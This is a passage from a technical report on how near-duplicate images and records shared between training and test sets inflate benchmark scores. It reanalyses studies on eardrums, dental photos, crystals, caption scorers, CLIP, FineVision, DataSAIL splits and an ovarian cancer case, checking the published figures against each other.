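Average precision (AP) runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a model finds more of the buildings with fewer false alarms. AP50 counts an outline as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, while AP75 requires three-quarters. The gap between seen and unseen images is 5.6 points on AP50 and 10.9 on AP75. The larger gap on AP75 is what one would expect from memorisation, because a model can find a new building from general knowledge but can trace a building precisely more easily if it saw the outline in training.

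The score on all images is almost the same as the score on seen images, so nearly all test images must have copies. If AP were a simple average over images, only about 2% would be unseen. Deleting the copies would therefore lower the score by 14 points, about as much as the gap between seen and unseen images. The lower score is also less certain, because test images without copies are exceptions in this dataset. If they come from unusual places, the model might have done worse on them anyway.

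The second large gap is in photographs of eardrums. In *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) audited three public collections of images for training models to recognise ear disease. In the collection from Chile, 84 of the 160 test images (52%) have a near-duplicate in training. The collection has 880 images of 180 patients, about five each, and sets of near-duplicates also average five images. Most near-duplicates are therefore probably successive shots of one ear, which splitting by patient would have kept in the same set.

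Four networks trained to tell normal from abnormal ears had a mean AUC of 0.99 on test images with a near-duplicate and 0.91 on the others. When the networks were trained on images with a black ellipse over the eardrum, which hid most of the medical evidence, the AUC fell to 0.88 on duplicated images and 0.61 on the others. The gap grew from 0.08 to 0.26. This resembles the brain-scan experiment, in which copies helped most where there was little real signal to learn.

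However, the figures for the masked images can't all be right. The reported AUCs for DenseNet-161 are 0.90 on the duplicated subset, 0.60 on the clean subset and 0.94 overall. An overall AUC is an average over all pairs of one abnormal and one normal image. The duplicated subset has 58 abnormal and 26 normal images, and the clean subset has 62 and 14. Even if the network had correctly ranked every pair with one image from each subset, its overall AUC would be at most 0.90.

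The confidence intervals also suggest that the clean-subset figures may come from a larger set of images than the 76 in the test set. The interval for the 0.60 score is 0.58 to 0.63, but with only 14 normal images it should be roughly 0.44 to 0.76. There is good evidence that scores were higher on duplicated images, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

The high scores on the Chilean data also have a cause that removing every duplicate would not fix. A model that used a single number for each image, the variation in colour saturation, reached an AUC of 0.89 there and 0.87 on a separate collection from Ohio.

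### Teeth: duplicates with a lower score

Char, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *From benchmark to user*, found an effect in the opposite direction. Their detector draws boxes around six visible conditions, such as caries and ulcers, in photographs of mouths. Of its 1,500 test images, 259 (17.3%) have a near-duplicate in the training set. Comparing the images without flipping or rotating them would have found only 124 of these, because the rest are mirrored or upside down.

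| Test images | Number | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500 | 0.7709 |
| Without duplicates | 1,241 | 0.7719 |
| Duplicates only | 259 | 0.6602 |

Deleting the duplicates raised the score by 0.001. For comparison, Char and colleagues instead deleted 259 ordinary test images with a similar mix of conditions and number of boxes, and repeated this 10,000 times. The change from deleting the duplicates fell well within the range of these trials. Their confidence interval allows for inflation of up to 0.012, so the test rules out a large effect on this measure but not a small one.

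The duplicated images scored lower for several reasons unrelated to duplication. They are more crowded, with about 8.8 boxes each against 6.0 on the other images. The metric is also unstable on them, because mean average precision weights all six conditions equally, however rare, and the duplicated images contain only three ulcers. The detector does best on ulcers, with an average precision of 0.957 on the full test set, so missing all three could by itself lower the score by a sixth of that, or 0.16, which is more than the whole gap of 0.11.

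The labels matter more for leakage. Only 57 of the 259 pairs (22%) have identical labels. All 24 pairs examined more closely showed the same photograph twice, but the labels differed in 20, usually because somebody had marked a whole condition on one copy and not on the other. A detector that memorised the training labels would therefore often be penalised on the test copy.

There is some evidence that the detector memorised the duplicated training examples. Its training included mirror images of the photographs, but no rotated or upside-down ones. Char and colleagues found that in the 139 pairs where it could have seen the test image's orientation during training, its predictions agreed better with the training copy's labels than with the test image's, by 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other 120 pairs, its predictions agreed better with the test image's labels, by 0.081. They can't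 explain the reversal, and they chose this grouping after seeing the results, so the analysis needs repeating on other data.

Deleting duplicates also had opposite effects on the test and validation scores. The validation set, which the developers used to choose the final version of the model, has almost the same share of duplicates as the test set (17.1%), but deleting them lowered the score from 0.758 to 0.748. Both changes are small compared with the effect of the choice of software. A newer version of the evaluation library lowered a stricter form of the metric by 0.012 on identical predictions, while deleting the test duplicates changed it by 0.001.

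Char and colleagues didn't retrain the detector, because its training had started from an earlier model that nobody kept. They say their test doesn't estimate what the detector would have scored if it hadn't been trained on the copies.

### Crystals: one set of duplicates, two opposite effects

A laboratory can identify a crystal by scattering X-rays off a powdered sample and recording the pattern of peaks. In *Learning Lattice Parameters from Powder X-Ray Diffraction Data Using Invariants*, Hofgard, Min and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the three lengths and three angles of the crystal's repeating unit from this pattern. They compared two models with the same architecture. The direct model outputs the six numbers. The indirect model outputs a smoother description of the crystal, which a search program converts into the six numbers.

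They split the crystals by chemical formula, but two different compounds can have almost the same structure. They therefore computed the cosine between each test pattern and its closest training pattern, and deleted test crystals above three thresholds. The table shows average errors on the full Materials Project, a public database of crystals:

| Test crystals deleted | Share deleted | Direct model, length error (Å) | Direct model, angle error | Indirect model, length error (Å) | Indirect model, angle error |
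|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.27 | 9.87° | 0.62 | 5.27° |
| Cosine above 0.999 | 1.1% | 1.27 | 9.76° | 0.63 | 5.33° |
| Cosine above 0.99 | 7.7% | 1.31 | 9.33° | 0.66 | 5.65° |
| Cosine above 0.95 | 21.1% | 1.37 | 9.01° | 0.73 | 6.21° |

As the threshold drops, the indirect model's errors rise, which is the usual sign of inflated scores. The direct model's angle error falls, so it did worse on the deleted crystals than on the others. Because these errors are averages over crystals, the error on the deleted ones can be calculated. For the 21.1% with a cosine above 0.95, the angle error is about 13° for the direct model and 2° for the indirect one, compared with 9° and 6° on the remaining crystals. The duplicated crystals are thus easier for the indirect model and harder for the direct one, although both were trained on the same data.

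Hofgard and colleagues call the change at the strictest threshold negligible, which is true of the average score. But the average isn't a sensitive test here, because removing 1.1% of a test set can't change it by much. Deleting those crystals raised the indirect model's angle error from 5.27° to 5.33°, the same rise expected if the model had made no error on them. It apparently predicted the near-duplicates almost perfectly.

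The two models may differ because of how they represent a crystal. Hofgard and colleagues explain that a tiny distortion can change the six numbers abruptly, which would make a similar training crystal a poor guide for the direct model. The indirect model's search also starts from the most similar entries in a precomputed database drawn from the Materials Project, which helps most when the database contains very similar crystals. If it includes the test crystals themselves, answers can also leak through the database, and comparing training and test patterns would not detect this.

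### Why the effects differ

| Test set | Share with a copy in training | Metric | Duplicated subset | Clean subset | Full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 8.9% | Accuracy | 97% | 72% | 74% |
| Buildings | Nearly all | Average precision | 79.7 | 65.4 | 79.4 |
| Eardrums, unmasked | 52% | AUC | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Mouths | 17.3% | Mean average precision | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

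The overlap rate explains much of the difference in the reported scores. CIFAR-100 has a larger gap between subsets than the buildings do, although the metrics are not strictly comparable. But only 8.9% of CIFAR-100's test images have a copy in training, so the copies raise the full score by about 2 points, compared with 14 for the buildings.

To raise the test score, a duplicate in the training set must also have the same label as the test copy. Two photographs of one eardrum will normally have the same diagnosis, so a network that recognises the ear classifies the test image correctly. In the mouth photographs, the two sets of labels disagree so often that recognising an image does little to raise the score. The same happened with the infant cry recordings that had conflicting labels.

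The remaining difference is how hard the duplicated items are to begin with, which neither deletion nor subset scores can measure. Char and colleagues' 10,000 control deletions come closest because they show the effect of removing similar items that have no copies. But photographs matched on the type and number of boxes may still differ in difficulty.

### Retraining without the copies: the caption audit

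The most careful retraining study is Zhang and colleagues' November 2026 audit of models that score image captions. After retraining, Pearl lost an extra 5.2 points on duplicated samples in the Polaris test set (95% interval 4.1 to 6.4 points).

The audit also covered a second model, DENEB, whose training data contain 50% of the same test set. DENEB's extra loss was 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8. The overlap had almost no effect on DENEB's score, whereas the first model's 68% overlap clearly inflated its score.

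The researchers could rule out one explanation, which is that the copies carried different answers. After averaging the human ratings for each caption, the two copies agreed exactly in 96.7% of cases for Pearl's training data and 99.9% for DENEB's. Two other differences remain:

- **Repetition.** Pearl's training set stores every human rating as a separate record, so a duplicated caption appears 6.4 times on average. DENEB's stores each caption once, with its mean rating.
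- **The model itself.** Some models memorise more than others, even from the same data.

The small neural network gained 8.4 points from the copies in Pearl's data but only 3.2 from those in DENEB's. Repetition therefore matters, but it isn't the only factor, because DENEB itself gained much less than 3.2 points.

#### A control for the lost data

Removing the copies also took away 13.7% of Pearl's training samples. To control for this loss, Zhang and colleagues trained another version that kept the copies but left out the same number of similar samples, none of which appeared in any test set. This version scored about 7 points higher on the duplicated samples than the version without copies, and no higher on the samples with unseen images. The loss of data therefore can't account for Pearl's drop.

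Comparing scores on duplicated and non-duplicated test samples without retraining would have been misleading here, because the result would mainly reflect the difference in their human ratings. Most of the non-duplicated samples share an image with the training data but have a different caption, and people gave the caption the lowest score in 84% of these samples. Many such captions don't belong to the image, which every modern model can detect. Kendall's τ also ignores pairs with equal human scores, and 71% of the pairs in this group are tied.

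The copies also changed the ranking on the Polaris test set. The version of Pearl trained with copies would have come first among 33 scoring methods in 99.8% of resampled test sets, while the version trained without them came twelfth.

The original papers are mostly not at fault, because each tested its own model on data outside its training set. The problem arises when a later paper uses an older model as a baseline on a newer test set. The older model Polos trained on 24.4% of the Nebula test set, and these copies raised its score there by 1.7 points, giving it an advantage over the newer method.

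Rigel can't be checked in this way because its developers released only one finished model and no training code. Zhang and colleagues could only compare its lead over an untrained method on duplicated samples with its lead on unseen ones. They found no significant inflation, but the same indirect test recovered only about half of the known effect on Pearl, so Rigel's score could still be inflated by a few points.

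### Removing test-like images from web-scale training data

Deciding which images count as copies is much harder with hundreds of millions of training images. An early example is CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web that can sort images into classes it was never specifically trained to recognise. It does unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the objects in the ImageNet photograph benchmark. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated whether similar drawings in CLIP's training data explained this result.

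LAION-400M, the web collection used for training, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity, from 35% on drawings with no close match in the training data to as much as 69% on those with a near-copy. This comparison alone does not show that the copies caused the score to nearly double.

Retraining gave a much smaller effect. For each drawing, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, and then deleted every web image that was closer to the drawing than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. The retrained model's accuracy changed as follows:

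| Images deleted from training | Number deleted | Accuracy on drawings | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.2% | 68.7% |
| Those closest to the drawings | 8.3 million | 44.8% | 68.3% |
| Those closest to ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 5.7 million | 46.9% | 68.7% |
| Those closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 44.1% | 68.1% |

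Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely changed, so the 5.4-point drop on drawings is not a general loss from having less data. If each copy helps only with its own test image, near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings can account for at most 3.1 points of the drop. The remaining 2.3 points or more must then come from losing training images that resemble the drawings without duplicating them. The third row supports this, because deleting images similar to a different test set also lowered accuracy on the drawings by 3.3 points.

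Whether those 2.3 points are inflation depends on what is claimed about the model. A model should learn to recognise a drawing of a dog from other drawings of dogs, so the points are inflation only if someone claims that it has never seen drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues deliberately left other drawings in the training data because they couldn't define the category precisely enough to decide, for example, whether it included tattoos. Either way, CLIP kept most of its advantage over a model trained only on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, which would be expected to get about 14% of the drawings right.

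#### FineVision

In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 public datasets into a collection of 24 million samples for training models that answer questions about images. They compared its images with those in 66 benchmarks, using embeddings designed to detect copies, and flagged every training image whose cosine similarity to a benchmark image was at least 0.95. They did the same for three older collections. Then they trained the same small model on each collection, with and without the flagged images, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks.

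| Training collection | Images | Share flagged | Average score | Drop after removing flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 38.9 | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 35.9 | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 44.6 | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 49.6 | 1.6 points |

The flagged share is a percentage of the training images, not of the benchmark images, so it falls as a collection grows if the number of flagged images stays the same. FineVision has the lowest share but the most flagged images, roughly 176,000 against 61,000 in The Cauldron. The share is also a poor guide to the drop in scores after removal, which was largest for Cambrian-7M. Subtracting the drops doesn't change the ranking of the four collections.

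Wiedmann and colleagues don't report a control in which they removed the same number of other images. Removing random images would not be enough. In the CLIP study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted 50 million images or more, and accuracy fell far more when they deleted the images closest to the test set than when they deleted random ones. Much of that difference must come from losing useful, similar images, since so few of the test images had true copies. A better control would be the one Zhang and colleagues used, in which they deleted samples that resemble the copies but match no test item.

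The flagged images also include false matches. Two charts with the same template but different numbers can score just above 0.95, even though the answer to a question about one is wrong for the other. Removing such charts from the training set takes away ordinary practice at reading charts, so the model will do worse on chart questions. Some of the 1.6 to 3.7 points is probably this kind of loss. Wiedmann and colleagues released FineVision with the flagged images still in it, because an image with a high cosine similarity isn't necessarily contaminated.

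## Splitting the same data in different ways, with an ovarian cancer case

An analyst can also keep every record, instead of deleting copies or retraining without them, and change only the split so that near-duplicates of each other are all in training or all in test. If the score then falls, copies may have inflated the original score. But a new split usually changes other things as well, so the drop reflects the combined effect of all these changes.

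### Building groups from similarity

A split by patient or study needs a label for each record. Without labels, the analyst can build groups from the data:

1. Screen the data as before and link every pair at or above the threshold.
2. Put two samples in the same group if a chain of links connects them.
3. Assign whole groups to the training set or the test set.

No pair above the threshold can then be divided between the training and test sets, because linked samples are always in the same group. But chains of links can put very different samples in one group, as with the book illustrations linked at 0.86.

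Suppose that five samples, A to E, are vectors in a plane, pointing at 0, 8, 20, 36 and 58 degrees. Neighbours in the chain then have cosines of 0.990 (A and B), 0.978 (B and C), 0.961 (C and D) and 0.927 (D and E). The groups merge as the threshold falls:

| Threshold | Groups | Lowest cosine inside a group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.985 | {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | 0.99 |
| 0.97 | {A, B, C}, {D}, {E} | 0.94 |
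| 0.95 | {A, B, C, D}, {E} | 0.81 |
| 0.92 | {A, B, C, D, E} | 0.53 |

At a threshold of 0.95, A and D share a group although their cosine similarity is only 0.81. An analyst who wants a test set of one sample has to choose E, the least typical of the five. At 0.92, all five samples are in one group, so no split is possible.

The same happens in large datasets. If links joined samples at random, an average of 1.5 links per sample would put 58% of the dataset in a single group. Real links tend to cluster among close relatives, which keeps groups smaller, but many links per sample still suggest that the split may not work.

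### Rice leaves at a threshold of 0.98

Singh, Singh and Dhelim (2026), in *Multi-objective Big Bang Big Crunch framework for reliable rice disease and variety*, used this method on Paddy Doctor, a public collection of rice photographs. They trained a small network to recognise the disease and the rice variety in each picture. To split the data, they represented each image by the 1,280 numbers that MobileNetV2, a network trained on everyday photographs, produces for it. They linked images with a cosine similarity above 0.98 and divided the resulting groups 70/20/10 into training, validation and test sets. Test accuracy was 90.6% for disease and 97.9% for variety. The article gives no score for an ungrouped split, so we can't tell from these figures how the grouping affected accuracy.

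To check for remaining leakage, they verified that each test image's five nearest neighbours in the same MobileNetV2 embedding were also in the test set. They also checked that highly similar pairs were mostly within one set. This kind of check is circular because the grouping already ensures that no pair above 0.98 in this embedding crosses the split, so finding none shows only that the code ran correctly. If a rotated or cropped copy has a cosine similarity of 0.90 in MobileNetV2, both the grouping and the audit miss it. A check with a perceptual hash, a different network, or the date and field of each photograph could find such copies.

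The published counts also give reason to doubt the grouping itself. The three sets contain 11,357, 3,245 and 1,623 images, which are within one image of 70%, 20% and 10% of the 16,225 total. A program that divides groups of different sizes would usually miss these targets by more than that. Most likely, almost every group held a single image, which would make the split nearly the same as a random one.

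That would be hard to reconcile with the neighbour check. In a random split with a 10% test set, all five nearest neighbours of a test image would be in the test set about once in 100,000 cases. The check would pass automatically if the program searched only the test images. The number of groups and the size of the largest one would settle the question, and any study that splits by similarity should report both.

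### DataSAIL: minimising similarity between folds

Instead of setting a threshold, a program can search for the split with the least similarity between its parts. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, present a Python package that does this for molecules, proteins, DNA and any other data with a similarity measure. They define a split's leakage as the sum of the similarities of all pairs of samples in different folds. The package looks for the split with the least leakage that keeps each fold close to its requested size and, optionally, keeps the mix of classes the same in every fold.

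An older definition takes each test sample's highest similarity to any training sample and averages these values. Joeres and colleagues consider this incomplete because it counts only the largest leak per test sample and ignores the validation set. But the largest leak is the one that matters most for near-duplicates, and the sum can hide it. In the five-sample chain, the sum for each possible test set of one sample is:

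| Test sample | Sum of cosines with the other four | Highest cosine with a training sample |
|---|---|---|
| E | 2.89 | 0.927 |
| A | 3.27 | 0.990 |
| B | 3.49 | 0.990 |
| D | 3.58 | 0.961 |
| C | 3.67 | 0.978 |

Both measures favour E, but the sum also ranks A as a better test sample than D, although A has a near-copy in the training set and D does not. A is far from D and E, and those two low cosines outweigh its high cosine with B. The effect is stronger in large datasets, where a few hundred copies add almost nothing to a sum over millions of pairs. Joeres and colleagues treat exact repeats as a simpler problem, which most splitting methods already handle by removing them.

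Finding the best split is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The package therefore approximates it by grouping the samples into a fixed number of clusters, 50 in most of the experiments, and using a standard optimisation program to assign whole clusters to folds. More clusters improved the splits only slightly, and not at all beyond 150. Unlike linking above a threshold, this method always produces folds of about the right size, but two near-duplicates can end up in different folds if they fall in different clusters.

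Joeres and colleagues tested the DataSAIL package on two collections of small molecules, QM8 and Tox21. They trained five kinds of model on 80% of the molecules, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over five splits. DataSAIL's splits had the lowest leakage of the methods compared. In general, the lower a split's leakage, the further the scores fell below those on random splits.

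They also used LP-PDBBind, which records how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Each record pairs a drug with a protein, so the program can keep similar drugs together, similar proteins together, or both. All the models did worst when it did both. Part of that drop may come from lost data. If the program sends 20% of the drugs and 20% of the proteins to the test side, a record is usable only when its drug and protein are on the same side. If drugs and proteins were paired at random, 64% of the records would go to training and 4% to testing, and the program would discard the other 32%. The models would then have a fifth less training data than under an ordinary 80:20 split.

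### Why a harder split measures two things at once

Joeres and colleagues conclude that their models struggle with molecules unlike those in the training data. This is not the same as showing that copies inflated the random-split scores. A similarity-based split keeps near-duplicates from being divided between the training and test sets, but it does the same for samples that are merely similar, which a model may encounter in use. The test set then differs from the training set more than future data would, which is a form of distribution shift.

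An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a model's accuracy depends only on how close the nearest training sample is:

| Nearest training sample | Accuracy | Share of future cases | Share of test set, random split | Share of test set, cluster split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 0.95 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Similar | 0.80 | 70% | 65% | 20% |
| Distant | 0.60 | 30% | 25% | 80% |
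| **Overall accuracy** | | **0.74** | **0.765** | **0.64** |

The random split overstates the model's accuracy on future cases by 0.025, while the cluster split understates it by 0.10. Treating the full 0.125 difference between the two splits as inflation would overestimate the random split's inflation fivefold.

Joeres and colleagues warn that their splits give overly pessimistic results if a model will be used on data that resembles its training data. They also cite work in which models that predict whether two proteins interact did very well on random splits but often performed close to chance on proteins unlike those in training. For studying poorly known proteins, the low score is the relevant one.

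When similarity correlates with the class labels, the program can produce splits with unbalanced classes. For example, if patients with a disease resemble one another more than they resemble healthy people, it can reduce the leakage sum by putting most patients on one side and most healthy people on the other. In such cases, Joeres and colleagues advise requiring the same class mix in every fold.

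To separate the effect of copies from that of shift, researchers can group samples at several similarity thresholds, starting with one so strict that it links only copies. A fall in the benchmark score at that threshold comes mostly from removing the inflation that copies caused. Further falls at looser thresholds come increasingly from shift. This works only if the similarity measure rates copies as more similar than ordinary relatives, and the ovarian cancer data show that it does not always do so.

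### The ovarian cancer case: one dataset, four scores

The paper that introduces the bioLeak package includes a case study testing whether gene expression in ovarian tumours predicts if a patient will be alive after three years. Korkmaz took the data from curatedOvarianData, a public collection of studies in a common format. The final dataset had 2,015 samples from 14 studies, with 50 to 376 samples per study. The data for each sample covered the 2,000 most variable genes that all the studies had measured.

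Korkmaz scored a penalised logistic regression, a linear model that shrinks the weights of less useful genes, in four arms. Each arm differs from the one before it in a single respect:

| Arm | Split | Genes | Leaked features | AUC | SD across folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Leave-one-study-out | Best 100 by t-test | None | 0.610 | 0.063 |
| Guarded, all genes | Leave-one-study-out | 2,000 | None | 0.682 | 0.079 |
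| Row-wise | Random five-fold | 2,000 | None | 0.717 | 0.025 |
| Leaky | Random five-fold | 2,000 | Three | 0.810 | 0.024 |

The total rise is 0.200, and each step has a different cause.

The guarded arm keeps only the 100 genes that best separate the two outcomes in the training data. The score is 0.072 higher without this filter, which Korkmaz attributes to the model's own penalty selecting genes more flexibly. Choosing genes within the training data is not leakage, so this gap can appear even if neither score is inflated.

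**Split (+0.035).** Under random folds, the training set contains other patients from the test patient's study, so the model can pick up that study's technical traces and, as Korkmaz notes, benefit from them. Leave-one-study-out also tests on one study at a time, whereas a random fold mixes patients from all 14 studies, whose survival rates differ. Ranking patients by the average survival in their study gives an AUC of 0.60 across the whole dataset, but 0.50 within a single study, where every patient has the same value. A model could therefore score higher under random folds just by identifying the study, without learning anything about the tumour.

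The difference of 0.035 is also small compared with the noise, at less than two standard errors. The leave-one-study-out scores have an SD of 0.079 over 14 studies, so their average has a standard error of about 0.021 if we treat the studies as independent.

**Leaked features (+0.093).** Korkmaz deliberately added three features that a real model should not have: the average outcome in the patient's study, the patient's own outcome with random noise added, and a summary of all the genes that also uses the test samples.

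#### Why the shares depend on the order

Korkmaz reports that leaked features account for 47% of the rise, gene selection for 36% and the split for 17%, and notes that these shares would differ if the changes were made in a different order. The study made the three changes in one of six possible orders, so it tested four of the eight possible combinations.

The published numbers allow a rough estimate of how much the order matters. The noisy outcome feature alone has an AUC of about 0.77. Korkmaz added it to a model that already scored 0.717, so it had little room to help. Had it been added first, to the guarded arm, it would have easily passed the t-test filter, since it separates the outcomes far better than any single gene does. The model could then have reached about 0.77 from this feature alone. Leaked features would have accounted for at least 0.16 of the 0.200 gap, or 80%, and the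 other two steps for the rest. The estimate that leakage causes 47% of the gap therefore holds only for the order Korkmaz used.

### The inflation measure and what it combines

The package has its own measure of inflation, the Delta Leakage Sensitivity Index. The user cross-validates a suspect model and a guarded model on the same folds, repeats this with new folds, and subtracts the guarded score from the suspect score in each repeat. The index is a robust average of these differences that gives unusual repeats less weight.

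For the ovarian data, Korkmaz ran 20 repeats with folds that kept each batch together. Leave-one-study-out would not have worked because it produces the same folds in every repeat. The leaky model averaged 0.791 and the guarded one 0.611. The index was 0.181, with a 95% interval of 0.174 to 0.187, and the plain average of the differences was 0.180.

The two models shared the same folds, so the split cannot have contributed to the index, although Korkmaz writes that it captures the combined effect of all three changes. If the models were otherwise the same as in the four arms, the index combines the effects of the leaked features and the gene filter. The filter is not leakage, and it alone made a difference of 0.072 in the four-arm comparison, so calling the whole 0.181 inflation would overstate how much of the leaky score is false.

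The narrow interval describes how much the difference varies when the same 2,015 patients are split into new folds, not how much it would vary in another set of patients. The p-value of 0.0001 is the smallest that a test with 10,000 random draws can give.

The index can hardly detect duplicates, which is its main limitation for this report's question. A copy that crosses the split does so for both models, so whatever it adds to both scores cancels when one is subtracted from the other. To measure the effect of copies with this index, one model would have to be trained with the copies and the other without them, on otherwise identical folds.

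The package's permutation test, which compares the score with scores for shuffled outcomes, doesn't distinguish leaky models from leak-free ones either. It gave p = 0.002 in all four arms, the lowest value possible with 500 shuffles. A leak-free model that has learned something real also beats shuffled outcomes.

### What the duplicate screen counted

Using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.995, Korkmaz also found 21,435 near-duplicate pairs across splits under leave-one-study-out and 33,885 under random folds. Korkmaz suggests that they are probably technical replicates or near-identical profiles of the same patients in different studies.

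True copies can't account for the 21,435 pairs counted under leave-one-study-out. The 2,015 samples form 2,029,105 possible pairs, of which 1.1% were counted under leave-one-study-out and 1.7% under random folds. On average, each sample has 21 partners under leave-one-study-out and 34 under random folds. Under leave-one-study-out, all of a sample's partners come from other studies, so even if all 14 studies had included every patient's tumour once, each sample would have only 13 partners. If every sample had exactly one copy in another study, there would be about 1,007 pairs, less than 5% of the count. Ovarian cancer data probably does contain some true copies, since doppelgangR found 43 probable duplicates between two Japanese studies.

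Random five-fold cross-validation separates about 80% of all pairs, so 33,885 separated pairs imply about 42,300 flagged pairs in total. Leave-one-study-out separates every pair whose two samples come from different studies, and no others, so its count gives the number of pairs that cross studies.

| Flagged pairs | Total | Separated by leave-one-study-out | Separated by random five-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
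| From different studies | 21,435 | 21,435 | about 17,200 |
| From the same study | about 20,900 | 0 | about 16,700 |
| **All** | **about 42,300** | **21,435** | **33,885** |

Given the range and median of the study sizes, pairs from the same study make up between 7% and 12% of all possible pairs but half of the flagged pairs. Two samples from one study are therefore roughly ten times as likely to be flagged as two from different studies. Shared laboratory conditions would produce this pattern. A few studies that measured many tumours twice would also produce it, but that would again require an implausible number of replicates.

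#### The settings behind the count

The package's default similarity measure, uncentred cosine, can score nearly every pair of expression profiles above 0.995. Only about 2% of pairs reached that score here, probably because the 2,000 most variable genes differ more between patients than the average gene does. The pairs the screen found seem to be the most similar of the ordinary pairs, not a separate group of copies.

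The case study has 2,015 samples, which also puts it in the range where the documentation and the code in *R/audit.R* differ on whether the limit of 50 neighbours per sample applies. *Package {bioLeak}*, the manual for version 0.3.8 (Korkmaz, 2026), still gives the higher starting point of 3,000 samples. Two analysts could therefore run the same script on the same data and get different counts if only one of them has the optional search library RANN installed.

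Korkmaz does not report whether the limit of 50 applied. If it did, the counts are probably too low, because samples have an average of 42 flagged partners and many would have reached the limit. The nearest neighbours tend to come from the same study, so the missing pairs would mostly be between studies, and those are the pairs that matter for leave-one-study-out splits. Both counts exceed the default maximum of 5,000 returned pairs, so Korkmaz must have raised it.

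According to the change log on R-universe (2026), version 0.3.0 added an option to replace each sample's values with their ranks before the comparison. Like Pearson correlation, ranking does not remove the profile that all tumours share, so the analyst still has to subtract the gene means before running the audit.

The detector has had little testing. Korkmaz's simulations cover 9,000 datasets and four kinds of leakage, but none of the datasets contains planted duplicates. One of the package's automated tests, *test scalability threshold*, plants a single near-copy among random data and passes if the audit returns at least one pair, so it would still pass if the audit flagged thousands of unrelated pairs. The audit's summary marks duplicate overlap as present if even one pair is flagged, so uncentred expression data will nearly always trigger the warning.

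### Did duplicates inflate the guarded score?

Korkmaz states that the duplicates do not inflate the guarded AUC, because leave-one-study-out keeps replicates from the same study on the same side of the split. Leave-one-study-out does keep such replicates together, but none of them are among the 21,435 pairs. The manual defines a reported pair as one that crossed between training and test data in at least one fold, which under leave-one-study-out can happen only if the two samples come from different studies. Whenever one of them is in the test set, the other is in the training set.

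Korkmaz also suggests that near-identical samples from different studies contribute to the higher scores under random folds, but the table indicates the opposite effect. When a patient's tumour appears in two studies, leave-one-study-out always has one copy in training while the other is tested, whereas random folds do so only 80% of the time. Such copies would make the leave-one-study-out score too high and the rise of 0.035 under random folds too small. Only copies within a study could help to explain the rise.

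So the reason given does not support the claim, although the claim may still be true. Most of the flagged pairs probably come from different patients, so the model has nothing to memorise from them beyond the normal resemblance between tumours. The study never retrained the model without the flagged samples, so its results cannot show whether the claim is true.

The number of pairs does not even give the overlap rate. The 21,435 pairs could involve every sample in the dataset or as few as 215 of them (11%). More important, the true overlap rate, which counts only real copies, is unknown. We can at least work out how much a given rate could matter. Suppose that the same share of survivors and non-survivors have a true copy in training, and that the model ranks every comparison involving one of them correctly. The AUC without copies would then be:

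| Share of test samples with a true copy | AUC without copies | Largest possible inflation of 0.610 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.594 | 0.016 |
| 5% | 0.568 | 0.042 |
| 10% | 0.519 | 0.091 |

These are worst cases. A penalised linear model with 100 genes and about 1,900 training samples cannot memorise many individual patients, so the real effect would be much smaller. It might be larger with all 2,000 genes than with 100, because the model could fit individual profiles more closely. If so, some of the 0.072 gained by dropping the gene filter could also be inflation, because the same copies appear in both the training and test sets in each arm.

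The dataset contains the information for a better test. Each study records how many days after diagnosis or treatment a patient died. Two records of one patient should agree on that number, while two unrelated patients rarely will. Unlike a second look at the same cosines, this check is independent of the gene expression. An analyst could:

1. Subtract each gene's mean within each study and list the most similar pairs from different studies.
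2. Keep the pairs whose survival times and other clinical details agree.
3. For each test study, delete the confirmed copies from the training data, retrain the model and score it on the same test patients.
4. Repeat step 3, deleting the same number of similar but unconfirmed samples instead, as in the caption audit.

The difference between the scores in steps 3 and 4 would estimate the inflation of the guarded AUC. Using a similarity-based split on the original screen instead would probably put most of the 2,015 profiles into one group, because there are about 42 links per sample at 0.995. Too few profiles would remain outside that group for a useful test set. Grouping only the confirmed pairs would keep almost all the data usable and make any fall in the score easier to attribute to the copies.
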